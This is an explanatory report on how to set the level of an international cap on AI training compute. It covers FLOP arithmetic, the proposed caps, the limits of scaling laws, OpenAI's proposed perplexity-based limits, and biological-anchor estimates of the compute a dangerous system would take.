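# Choosing the level of a training-compute cap when nobody knows where danger begins

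## What a training-compute cap is and what has to be decided

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. Several groups that worry about catastrophic risks from advanced AI want to make such a cap the core of an international agreement. Member states would forbid training runs above an agreed size on their territory, and inspectors would monitor large computing centres for violations. The groups' proposed limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference, and nobody knows how much computation it takes to build a system dangerous enough to justify the ban.

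A screening trigger is a milder rule. It sets a compute level above which a developer must report a run, or submit it for review or approval, but may still go ahead. The compute levels in European Union and Californian law are screening triggers. Most of the proposals combine a trigger at a lower level with a ban at a higher one.

### Operations, runs and orders of magnitude

A training-compute cap is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make a model, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or a cluster of linked chips can work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a plan for an enforceable pause on large training runs, treats FLOP as a proxy for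 what a model may be able to do and FLOP/s as a sign of what a cluster could train. A slow cluster can still reach a large total if it runs long enough, so a limit on training has to count total FLOP.

These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, so 10^26 is two orders of magnitude larger than 10^24, or a hundred times as large. The exponents look close together, so it is easy to underrate the gap between two proposals.

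A training run is the computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. For a language model, it has two parts. In pre-training, which has traditionally used much more of the computation, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers then shape and extend its abilities, for instance by training it on worked examples or by rewarding correct answers.

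A model's training-compute total depends on which computations are counted. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for preventing the development of superhuman general AI. Its appendixes would count every computation that could have changed the finished model, including data preparation, pre-training and any later fine-tuning. If a small model learns from a larger model's outputs, the larger model's training would count too, so a developer could not evade the cap by training a huge model and copying its abilities into a small one. Trial models that a person examines and discards would not count. A cap defined this way would limit the size of each run but not how many attempts a company could make just below the cap.

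### What a run of a given size takes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, calculates that a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 730 days on 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. The run would cost around a million dollars. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has in its cluster. The 730 days imply that each chip does about 10^15 useful operations a second, and the other entries below are calculated from that rate.

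| Training compute | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7 days | 3 hours | 17 minutes | 2 minutes | $10,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours | $1 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 20 years | 4 months | 12 days | 28 hours | $10 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 200 years | 3 years | 4 months | 12 days | $100 million |
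| 10^27 FLOP | 2,000 years | 32 years | 3 years | 4 months | $1 billion |

The times don't account for losses from linking many chips, so real runs on the larger clusters would take longer. The costs simply scale up MIRI's million-dollar figure, which reflects the price of rented chips in late 2025, and exclude salaries and failed experiments.

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, whose weights OpenAI published later that year, took about 5 × 10^24. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of MIRI's proposed treaty, gives both estimates, which come from the research institute Epoch AI. Both models are a little above the lowest proposed cap. Many of the largest models have no confident estimate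 because their developers do not publish the data, but by one count, repeated in MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, the first being GPT-4. A cap at 10^24 or 10^25 would forbid runs of a kind that companies had already completed many times.

The number of FLOP needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls from year to year as training methods improve, a trend called algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that it falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a ninth of the compute is enough after two years. MIRI thinks more recent data point to a much faster decline. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold reduction on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

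### Why limit compute at all

Those who propose a cap want to prevent certain capabilities, and MIRI would prefer to limit those capabilities directly. But a developer finds out what a model can do by testing it after training, and by then a dangerous model may already be impossible to contain. Scher and colleagues add that once such a model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which calls for much more intrusive monitoring. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that tests are designed to find dangers somebody has thought of and can miss others.

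Compute can be counted before there is any model to test, because a developer planning a run knows how many chips it will use and for how long. If a cloud company owns the chips, it bills by the hour, and Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that it can easily work out the accumulated total from the bill.

The hardware also comes from few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how inspectors might enforce such agreements, note that one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. They judge that production is concentrated enough for governments to track new chips from the factory onward.

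Finding chips that already exist is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders can mostly detect a facility of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is deliberately concealing it, chiefly by its cooling equipment in satellite images. Below that size detection gets much worse, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. They concede that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis and that a determined state might hide something larger. Going by the table above, a hidden cluster of just under 10,000 chips would pass 10^24 in a little over a day and 10^26 in about four months, but would take more than three years to pass 10^27. A high cap is therefore easier to police than a low one. MIRI agrees, but says that it gave this little weight in choosing 10^24.

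A serious objection to relying so heavily on compute is that it measures the risk of harm only indirectly. Capability is an imperfect guide to risk, and compute is one step further away. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and recommends using it as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. A harmless model caught by the filter faces only some extra paperwork and a test. A cap would prevent that model from being trained, and it would not stop a dangerous model that needs less compute than expected. The case for a cap therefore has to be that waiting for closer scrutiny is too dangerous.

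### An onset that nobody can locate and that moves

The danger onset is the lowest amount of training compute at which a run could produce a system with unacceptable capabilities, given the algorithms available at the time. If regulators knew this number and it didn't change, they would set the cap just below it. MIRI describes the aim similarly, as letting the world have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk.

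Nobody knows how much training compute would produce unacceptable capabilities. Scher and colleagues say this of "particularly dangerous" capabilities in general, and MIRI says it of superintelligence and of an AI that could do AI research by itself. The uncertainty is partly about the technology and partly about which capabilities count as unacceptable. MIRI worries about superintelligence, or any other system that might escape human control, but notes that someone worried mainly about unemployment might want a cap low enough that no new model surpassed the existing ones, since even modest gains could eliminate jobs. Two people who agree about the technology could therefore disagree about where danger begins, so whoever sets a cap has to say which capabilities it is meant to prevent.

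The amount of training compute at which danger begins also falls as algorithms improve. If algorithms need a third as much compute each year, a capability that requires 10^27 FLOP today would require 10^24 in a little over six years. The published proposals span that same range, so the gap between the lowest and highest caps equals about six years of algorithmic progress, or three if the true rate is tenfold. Negotiation takes up some of this time. MIRI imagined its agreement taking effect one to two years after it published the proposal. At the threefold rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what had previously taken between 3 and 9 × 10^24, a range that includes the training compute of both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B.

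MIRI proposes restricting research on better training algorithms as well as training runs. Without such restrictions, Scher and colleagues argue, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor those computers, and think it morally undesirable to try. If the restrictions worked, the amount of compute at which danger begins would fall more slowly, and a given cap would last longer. It is very uncertain that they would work, because an algorithm is much easier to hide than a computing centre.

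### The levels on the table

The earliest of these proposals set low caps. *Taking Control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) recommended an initial ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, with regulation of smaller runs above a second, lower threshold. A draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, has the same ban and starts regulation at 10^21 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), a plan meant to hold off extinction risk from AI for at least 20 years, sets the ban a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals.

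| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Oversight begins at | Related limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil (2023) | 10^24 FLOP | a lower "danger threshold" | none listed |
| Scher and colleagues (2025), MIRI | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) | post-training above 10^23 FLOP forbidden |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | 10^25 FLOP, as Koopmanschap and Barten classify it | none listed | none listed |
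| Miotti and colleagues (2025) | 10^27 FLOP, as Koopmanschap and Barten report it | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | hardware speed above 10^19 FLOP/s forbidden; licence for modifications that increase capabilities |
| Aguirre (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (registration) | running a model above 10^20 FLOP/s forbidden |

The 10^25 entry is the least certain. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a strict limit, above which training is prohibited, and Koopmanschap co-wrote the paper in question with Al Ramiah and others. But the paper mentions 10^25 only as a figure that regulatory proposals "often cite" for an initial ceiling, and crossing such a ceiling triggers "higher scrutiny", which makes it a screening threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues do want a mechanism that stops runs above some critical level, but they probably did not mean to specify that level.

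The gap between the strictest and loosest proposals is also a little smaller than it looks from the exponents alone, because under either of the 10^27 proposals a run of 10^26 FLOP would still need a licence or an entry in a government register. MIRI would forbid that run and require approval for runs ten thousand times smaller. MIRI also sets a separate limit on post-training, the further training of a finished model, which can add abilities with much less compute than training a new one. The most similar rule is in *A Narrow Path*, which, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, requires a licence for any modification that increases a model's capabilities, without setting a FLOP threshold.

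Every plan allows its cap to be changed. Under MIRI's treaty, a technical body updates the thresholds. In an emergency, its head can change them for up to thirty days before the governing council, initially the United States and China, has to approve. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could offer something like provable guarantees of safety.

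### The order of the decisions

Setting or judging a training-compute cap involves several questions that are easy to confuse. It helps to take them in an order where each answer helps with the next.

1. How closely does training compute track capability, and where do the two come apart? If the link is too loose, no level will do the job.
2. What range of values for the danger onset does the evidence support?
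3. Does danger begin at a point, or does the risk climb gradually with scale? A cap just below a cliff can make sense where a cap partway up a slope does not.
4. What would the world lose from a cap that forbids safe runs, and what would it lose from one that permits a dangerous run?
5. Which rule should turn these estimates into a choice, given that the probabilities are themselves partly guesswork?
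6. From what known quantity should the cap be measured? The largest run that has so far done no unacceptable harm is one candidate.
7. How many orders of magnitude should separate the cap from that anchor, allowing for algorithmic progress and for errors in the estimates?
8. When should the limit move, and is it better to start low and loosen or to start high and tighten?
9. Should crossing the line mean a ban or an inspection? The answer can reopen the earlier ones, since an inspection that costs a developer a few weeks can sensibly begin at a much lower level than a prohibition.

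## How closely training compute tracks capability

A training-compute cap is useful only if models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. On average they are, and developers can forecast quite accurately how well a model trained with more compute will predict text. Setting a cap requires forecasting what the model will be able to do, which is much harder.

### Loss and scaling laws

A language model reads text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that did come next. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. Developers average the loss over a large body of text that the model has not seen in training. Perplexity is e raised to this average,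 so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity" is therefore another name for the average loss.

A scaling law is an equation that relates loss to the size of a training run. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a proposal for companies to trade FLOP allowances, uses a simple form in which loss is proportional to 1/x^k, where x is the number of FLOP and k is positive. Better training methods make k larger, so reaching a given loss takes fewer FLOP.

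Suppose that a run of 10^24 FLOP reaches a loss of 1.00 and that k is 0.05. Both numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so runs of 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP reach 0.89, 0.79 and 0.71. Across the thousandfold range of proposed caps, the loss falls by less than a third. Small differences in loss also correspond to large differences in compute. Going from 0.80 to 0.78, for example, takes about 1.7 times as many FLOP.

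Developers fit a curve of loss against training compute to a series of small runs, then extend it to predict the loss of a large one. The predictions are accurate enough that developers plan very expensive runs around them.

### Why a predicted loss does not give a predicted ability

Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens depend on ordinary things like grammar and common phrases. Finding a security flaw in a program might depend on a few tokens in a million, so a model could get much better at it while its loss hardly changed.

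The way people test abilities further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A model gets a multiple-choice question right only when it gives the correct option a higher probability than the wrong ones. Accuracy can therefore stay at chance while the loss falls steadily, and improve only once the loss reaches a particular level. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) reports this pattern from earlier work.

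Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-analysed existing data on how performance on particular tasks changes as pre-training loss falls. Performance closely fit a straight-line trend on only 18 of 46 tasks (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse as models grew, improved and then declined, jumped suddenly, was noisy, or showed no trend. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely alter the trend.

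Average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found that mean error over many tasks follows pre-training loss predictably, and left the prediction of single tasks to future work. This finding is somewhat useful to a developer who wants a generally better model, but less useful for setting a cap, because the abilities that worry regulators are specific ones, such as attacking computer systems or carrying out AI research without human help.

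Loss also tracks capability much more closely within one family of models than across families. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that pre-training loss corresponds to capability across changes in scale, network design and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), as long as the training data stays the same. A single developer can hold its data fixed, but a treaty would cover every developer in the member states, each with its own data.

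### What a FLOP count leaves out

**Data quality.** In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) used a small model of 125 million parameters (weights) to score candidate training text, discarded some of it based on the scores, and trained larger models on the rest. The filtering significantly improved the larger models' results on later tests. Gains like this are hard to express in FLOP because they depend on how bad the unfiltered text was.

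Some of the apparent gain may also come from training text that resembles the test. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) found that models scored higher on standard benchmarks when the words in their training text overlapped more with those in the benchmark. Among training sets with similar overlap, larger ones still gave better scores. A regulator comparing the scores of two models trained with equal FLOP could mistake a well-matched training set for greater ability.

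The effect of post-training on capability has the best measurements, though they are old. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) expresses each improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to multiply pre-training compute to get the same benefit. One case is Toolformer, a model of about 6 billion parameters fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. On some tasks it did better than OPT, which took about seven times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tasks was more than 7. Across tasks, the gain ranged from 1 (no benefit) to more than 20.

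Toolformer's fine-tuning took about 10^19 FLOP, around 0.1% of the compute used in pre-training. MIRI's proposed limit on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, is ten thousand times larger. Such a limit would restrict the compute-heavy post-training behind modern reasoning models but not small additions like Toolformer's.

**Reasoning at run time.** A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. A user can also have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Both raise capability without further training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training FLOP when a model answers in a single pass may need only 10^24 when the user uses enough compute at run time. This hundredfold difference is a rough guess, not a measurement.

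The user pays for the extra run-time compute on every question. Someone who wants one answer to a hard problem can afford that more easily than someone who wants to run a million copies. The training thresholds in the EU's AI Act (10^25 FLOP) and in a since-revoked US executive order (10^26 FLOP) do not cover run-time compute. Among the proposed caps, *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan come closest to covering it, since both limit computing speed.

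**Distillation** trains a small model on the outputs of a more capable one. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from a company that develops language models, lists it among the ways to raise capability without a matching rise in compute, but does not estimate the size of the effect. The primer cites Cohere's own Aya 23 as an example. Its 8-billion-parameter version outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion, but BLOOM is about two years older, so other improvements in method must account for part of the difference. Distillation also requires a more capable model to learn from, and under a global cap that everyone obeyed, the best ones would be those trained before the cap took effect.

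**What counts towards the total.** The usual estimate for a single pre-training run is six FLOP per parameter per token. OPT had 66 billion parameters and trained for 140,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each, which gives 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. People disagree about what else to add to that figure.

Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a student model that learns from a teacher model that took 10^26 FLOP to train (these figures are invented). The student's total is 10^24 FLOP if only its own training counts, and 1.01 × 10^26 if the teacher's counts too, as Aguirre proposes. Counting the teacher's training raises the total by two orders of magnitude, from the lowest proposed cap to well above the 10^25 cap.

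### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab, made a general argument against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay, and Cohere's primer adapts it for policymakers. Cohere has an interest in the outcome because it trains models that such thresholds might one day cover.

Hooker argues that thresholds work where the measured quantity relates directly to the harm. Doctors use a threshold for low birth weight, for example, because clear evidence connects weight to risk. In Hooker's view, training compute has no such relationship with risk, because compute is a poor guide to capability and capability is a poor guide to risk.

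According to the primer, capability also depends on data quality, post-training and network design. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats in images, and a year later other researchers solved the same task with two ordinary processor cores and four graphics chips. Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, performs worse than Llama-3 with 8 billion. Some studies have found that performance on certain tasks falls as compute rises. The primer says risk also depends on the content of the training data, the setting in which people use the model and the developer's safety work.

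The primer also warns that developers might design models to stay under the threshold without making them any safer, while regulators spend their time on large but harmless models. It adds that because almost no model had reached the legal thresholds in 2024, officials might neglect harms that existing models were already causing.

The comparison of model sizes is weaker evidence than it looks. It measures size in parameters, and a small model trained on a lot of text can take more FLOP than its size suggests. The models also come from different years, so the comparison mixes the effect of compute with a year or two of better methods. It is a strong argument against leaving a threshold fixed for years, but much weaker evidence on whether a run of 10^26 FLOP gives a more capable model than a run of 10^24 at the same date and with the same methods.

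Training compute can overstate or understate a model's capability, but only understating it makes a cap unsafe. The post-training and run-time gains described above all make compute understate capability, because they make small models stronger. When compute overstates capability, as it did for Falcon, a large model that turned out weak, the cap forbids a run that would have been harmless.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept Hooker's premise but dispute the conclusion. According to Ansari's summary of the debate, Pistillo and colleagues accept that thresholds must be combined with capability tests and monitoring of released models, and Erben and colleagues propose a method for defining and updating the EU's threshold but leave run-time compute as an open problem. Ansari considers a threshold a useful first screen but not a system of regulation.

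Al Ramiah and colleagues want a threshold that can trigger a pause, and they propose that regulators adjust it whenever a model matches the previous best performance with less compute. Capability tests would then calibrate the threshold, although the group does not trust them to trigger a pause directly. Adjusting the threshold answers much of Hooker's complaint about fixed numbers, but the adjustment comes after somebody has trained the more efficient model.

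Hooker was writing about thresholds that bring extra scrutiny, and her argument has more force against a ban.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal loss measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers normally keep such figures secret. Pachocki argued that loss is a better measure of progress than benchmarks, which models soon saturate, and that the industry should use it to set shared limits. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training.

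The last column below converts each figure into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct next tokens, assuming the figures use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Model or stage | Abilities OpenAI associates with it | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation | 37% |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | productive step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
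| below 0.8 | newest models | major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | above 45% |
| about 0.76 | an upgraded model given open mathematics problems | groundbreaking mathematical results | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | not yet reached | unknown, but Pachocki expects further major abilities | 50–51% |

The typical probability rose by about ten percentage points between the first model behind ChatGPT and a model that resolves open problems in mathematics. Pachocki stresses nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. He extrapolates from recent progress to the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and says OpenAI may not yet be testing for whatever appears there.

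He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. An industry standard would specify the first limit and the milestone required to pass it, and further limits would follow.

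Pachocki considers limits urgent because he thinks AI systems could set off a rapid series of basic advances in pre-training "as soon as 2027", faster than safety work could keep up, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports. But *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he named neither the first limit nor a date for it. A week later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

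Pachocki lists four weaknesses of the measure, which Mint's *Explained* quotes at length:

- Developers use different test texts and different mixtures of training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances outside pre-training. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do and leaves its perplexity unchanged.
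- There is a floor below which loss cannot fall, because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows where the floor is. Near it, small improvements in perplexity would stand for larger gains in ability.

Scores are hard to compare partly for a technical reason. A tokenizer that cuts text into fewer, longer tokens gives the model fewer but harder guesses. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and a model averages a loss of 0.80 per token, or 800 in total. If another tokenizer cuts the same file into 900 tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 0.89 per token. In this invented example, the change of tokenizer alone accounts for most of the gap between GPT-4's score and 0.8. Lambert points out more generally, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, that changing the vocabulary size is enough to change a model's perplexity.

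Microsoft avoided this by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, with the same tokenizer, and reported 0.819. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that other companies report loss per byte of text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports publishing the scores but thinks they miss "at least half the picture". He points out that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, to post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pre-training began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3.

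Mowshowitz also doubts that lower perplexity caused the jump in mathematics, since so much else improved over the same period. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement, partly because the test text is code and recent models train more heavily on code. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers say that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate.

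Perplexity reflects better data and better algorithms as well as more compute, so a limit on perplexity, unlike a limit on FLOP, would not go out of date every time somebody found a more efficient way to pre-train. An employee of the evaluation group METR who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, preferred perplexity to compute for roughly this reason.

A FLOP total is known before a run begins and depends on chips that inspectors can look for. Perplexity can be measured only once training is under way, and checking it requires access to the model and an agreed secret test. A developer might also cheat. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable. With either measure, nobody knows the level at which danger begins.

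### How much capability grows when perplexity does not

Vladimir Ivanov of the research group Aether published his test on 30 November 2026, eight days after OpenAI's proposal. He wanted to know how fast models would keep improving if their base models, the models that pre-training produces, got no better at predicting text.

He took every open-weight reasoning model (one whose weights anybody can download) for which he had both the base model and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on his machine. This gave him 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The ECI combines results from many benchmarks.

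Ivanov measured the perplexity of each base model on three mixtures of text, made up of web pages, code and miscellaneous material, all written after the models' training data ended. He adjusted the scores so that they did not depend on the tokenizer. Then he fitted a linear equation:

ECI score = a + b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date of the finished model)

The important coefficient is c, the yearly gain in ECI among models whose base models have the same perplexity, so it captures whatever developers added after pre-training. Ivanov found a gain of 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

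The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year during the reasoning-model period (90% interval 11.6 to 14.9). At fixed perplexity, open-weight models gained 6.9 points a year, about half as fast (52% of the frontier rate, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%).

The result held on all three mixtures of text, which suggests that Ord's worry about code is less serious than it seemed, at least for these models. The estimate changed more when Ivanov included only one company's models, but 52% stayed within the margin of error of every variant.

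If the finding carries over to frontier companies, a limit on the perplexity of base models would at most halve the speed of progress, and might cut it by only a quarter, so it could not stop capability from growing. Ivanov doesn't think this rules out OpenAI's proposal, since half speed may be the right amount of slowing.

A limit on pre-training FLOP would probably slow progress less than a limit on perplexity. Once a model reaches a perplexity limit, its developer gains nothing from a more efficient pre-training method. Under a FLOP limit, the developer can use that method to reach a lower perplexity with the same compute, then add the post-training gains on top. Counting post-training compute toward the FLOP limit as well would make up some of the difference.

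Ivanov says his findings are far from certain to apply to closed models, and they could be off in either direction. Developers who could no longer improve their base models would move money and staff into post-training and run-time compute, which might then advance faster than they did in his sample. But the sample covers the first 18 months of open reasoning models, when the easiest gains from a new technique were still available, and those gains may run out.

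Open-weight developers can also learn from the outputs of closed models, so some of the improvement at fixed perplexity might come from better pre-training at other companies, which a limit on everyone would stop. Later models also tend to have better base models, so it is hard to separate the effect of the date from the effect of perplexity in a regression on only 19 points.

### How precise a FLOP figure can be

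The measurements give a sense of scale, though they don't combine into a proper error bar. Toolformer's gains ranged from nothing to more than 1.3 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute, depending on the task. Run-time compute is worth two orders of magnitude if Ansari's suggestion is right, and there is no reliable FLOP figure for the effect of data quality. Adding these gains would overstate the total because they overlap. Much of modern post-training teaches a model to use run-time compute well. It seems reasonable to assume that two models trained in the same year, with the same FLOP total under the same counting rule, could differ by one to two orders of magnitude in effective compute. That is a judgement from thin evidence, and the range could be wider for particular abilities.

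Ivanov's regression also provides a way to express the width in time. At 6.9 points a year, two models built on equally good base models but released 18 months apart would differ by about 10 ECI points. The open-weight frontier took around nine months to gain that much (six to fourteen, using his interval for the ratio). The 10-point estimate leaves out improvements in pre-training efficiency, so two models released 18 months apart with the same FLOP total would usually differ by more.

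With a band this wide, the difference between caps of 3 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 is meaningless for judging danger, although the law has to name an exact number. Whoever sets the cap can reasonably choose it to the nearest whole or half order of magnitude. The rule for counting compute needs as much care as the exponent, since it changed the same model's compute total a hundredfold in the distillation example.

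The top of the band also matters more for safety than the bottom. A developer who trains badly gets a weak model that endangers nobody, while one who uses the best data, the best post-training and a lot of run-time compute gets close to the most capable model a given FLOP total allows. The compute level at which danger begins depends on what a run *could* produce, so an estimate based on typical models, or on models tested before anyone has tried hard to draw out their abilities, will be too high.

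## Estimating how much compute a dangerous system would take

Someone setting a cap without knowing where danger begins can still estimate how likely it is to begin below a given level. They can do this with a probability distribution over orders of magnitude of training compute. The distribution assigns one probability to danger beginning between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, another to it beginning between 10^26 and 10^27, and so on until the probabilities add up to 100%. The probability that a cap permits a dangerous run is the sum of the probabilities for the ranges below it.

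Most published estimates concern transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A system might be able to attack computer networks or do AI research on its own well before that, so these estimates probably overstate the compute at which danger begins. Each estimate also applies only to the algorithms of a particular year.

### Biological anchors

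The best-known estimate starts from the human brain. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calculated training compute as a product:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second when it thinks at human speed. H is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience the model needs before feedback can show whether it did well. K × P^α is the number of such stretches it needs in training, which grows with its parameter count, P. Cotra estimated K and α from existing models.

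She tried the formula on a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumed 10^11 operations a second, 3 × 10^9 parameters and a horizon of one hour. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model would need about 6.5 × 10^10 hours of play, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it.

For a transformative model she set F at about 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and P at about 3 × 10^14. She was least sure of the horizon, H, and considered anything from one second to several years plausible, so she split it into three ranges and added three hypotheses based on other biological quantities.

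| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | computation in one brain from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | brain-scale network, feedback after about half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, horizon of years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | brain-scale network, feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
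| Long horizon | brain-scale network, feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | all computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | more than any of the above | not estimated | 10% |

Each hypothesis has its own distribution around its median. Cotra reduced the probability assigned to compute levels that developers had already tried, then combined the distributions using the weights. The median of the combined distribution is near 3 × 10^34. Only the two hypotheses with the lowest compute estimates have much probability below 10^27, so her 2020 figures implied only a few per cent chance that a run of that size would be enough.

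The weights are personal judgements, as she said, but the largest error was in her estimate of how fast better algorithms would reduce the compute requirement, the part of the forecast on which she had spent the least time. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and assumed slower progress for a transformative task. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, puts her assumption at about 30% a year and the actual rate at about 200%, a threefold improvement each year. Image recognition was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the gains.

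By 2022, Cotra had moved her forecast for transformative AI from the 2050s to 2040. Tom Davidson extended her model in 2023 to let AI speed up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox checked Davidson's version and found that effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold used in the model. With the corrected growth rates, the model gave 2030.

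The same correction applies to a FLOP estimate. Six years of threefold annual progress divide the requirement by 729, so Cotra's middle estimate of 3 × 10^34 becomes about 4 × 10^31 in 2026, and the short-horizon median of 10^31 becomes about 1.4 × 10^28. Some forecasts haven't made this correction. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, used Cotra's 10^36.5 FLOP as its central requirement, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. The two hypotheses that matter most for a cap, to which Cotra gave a combined quarter of the weight, have medians below that range.

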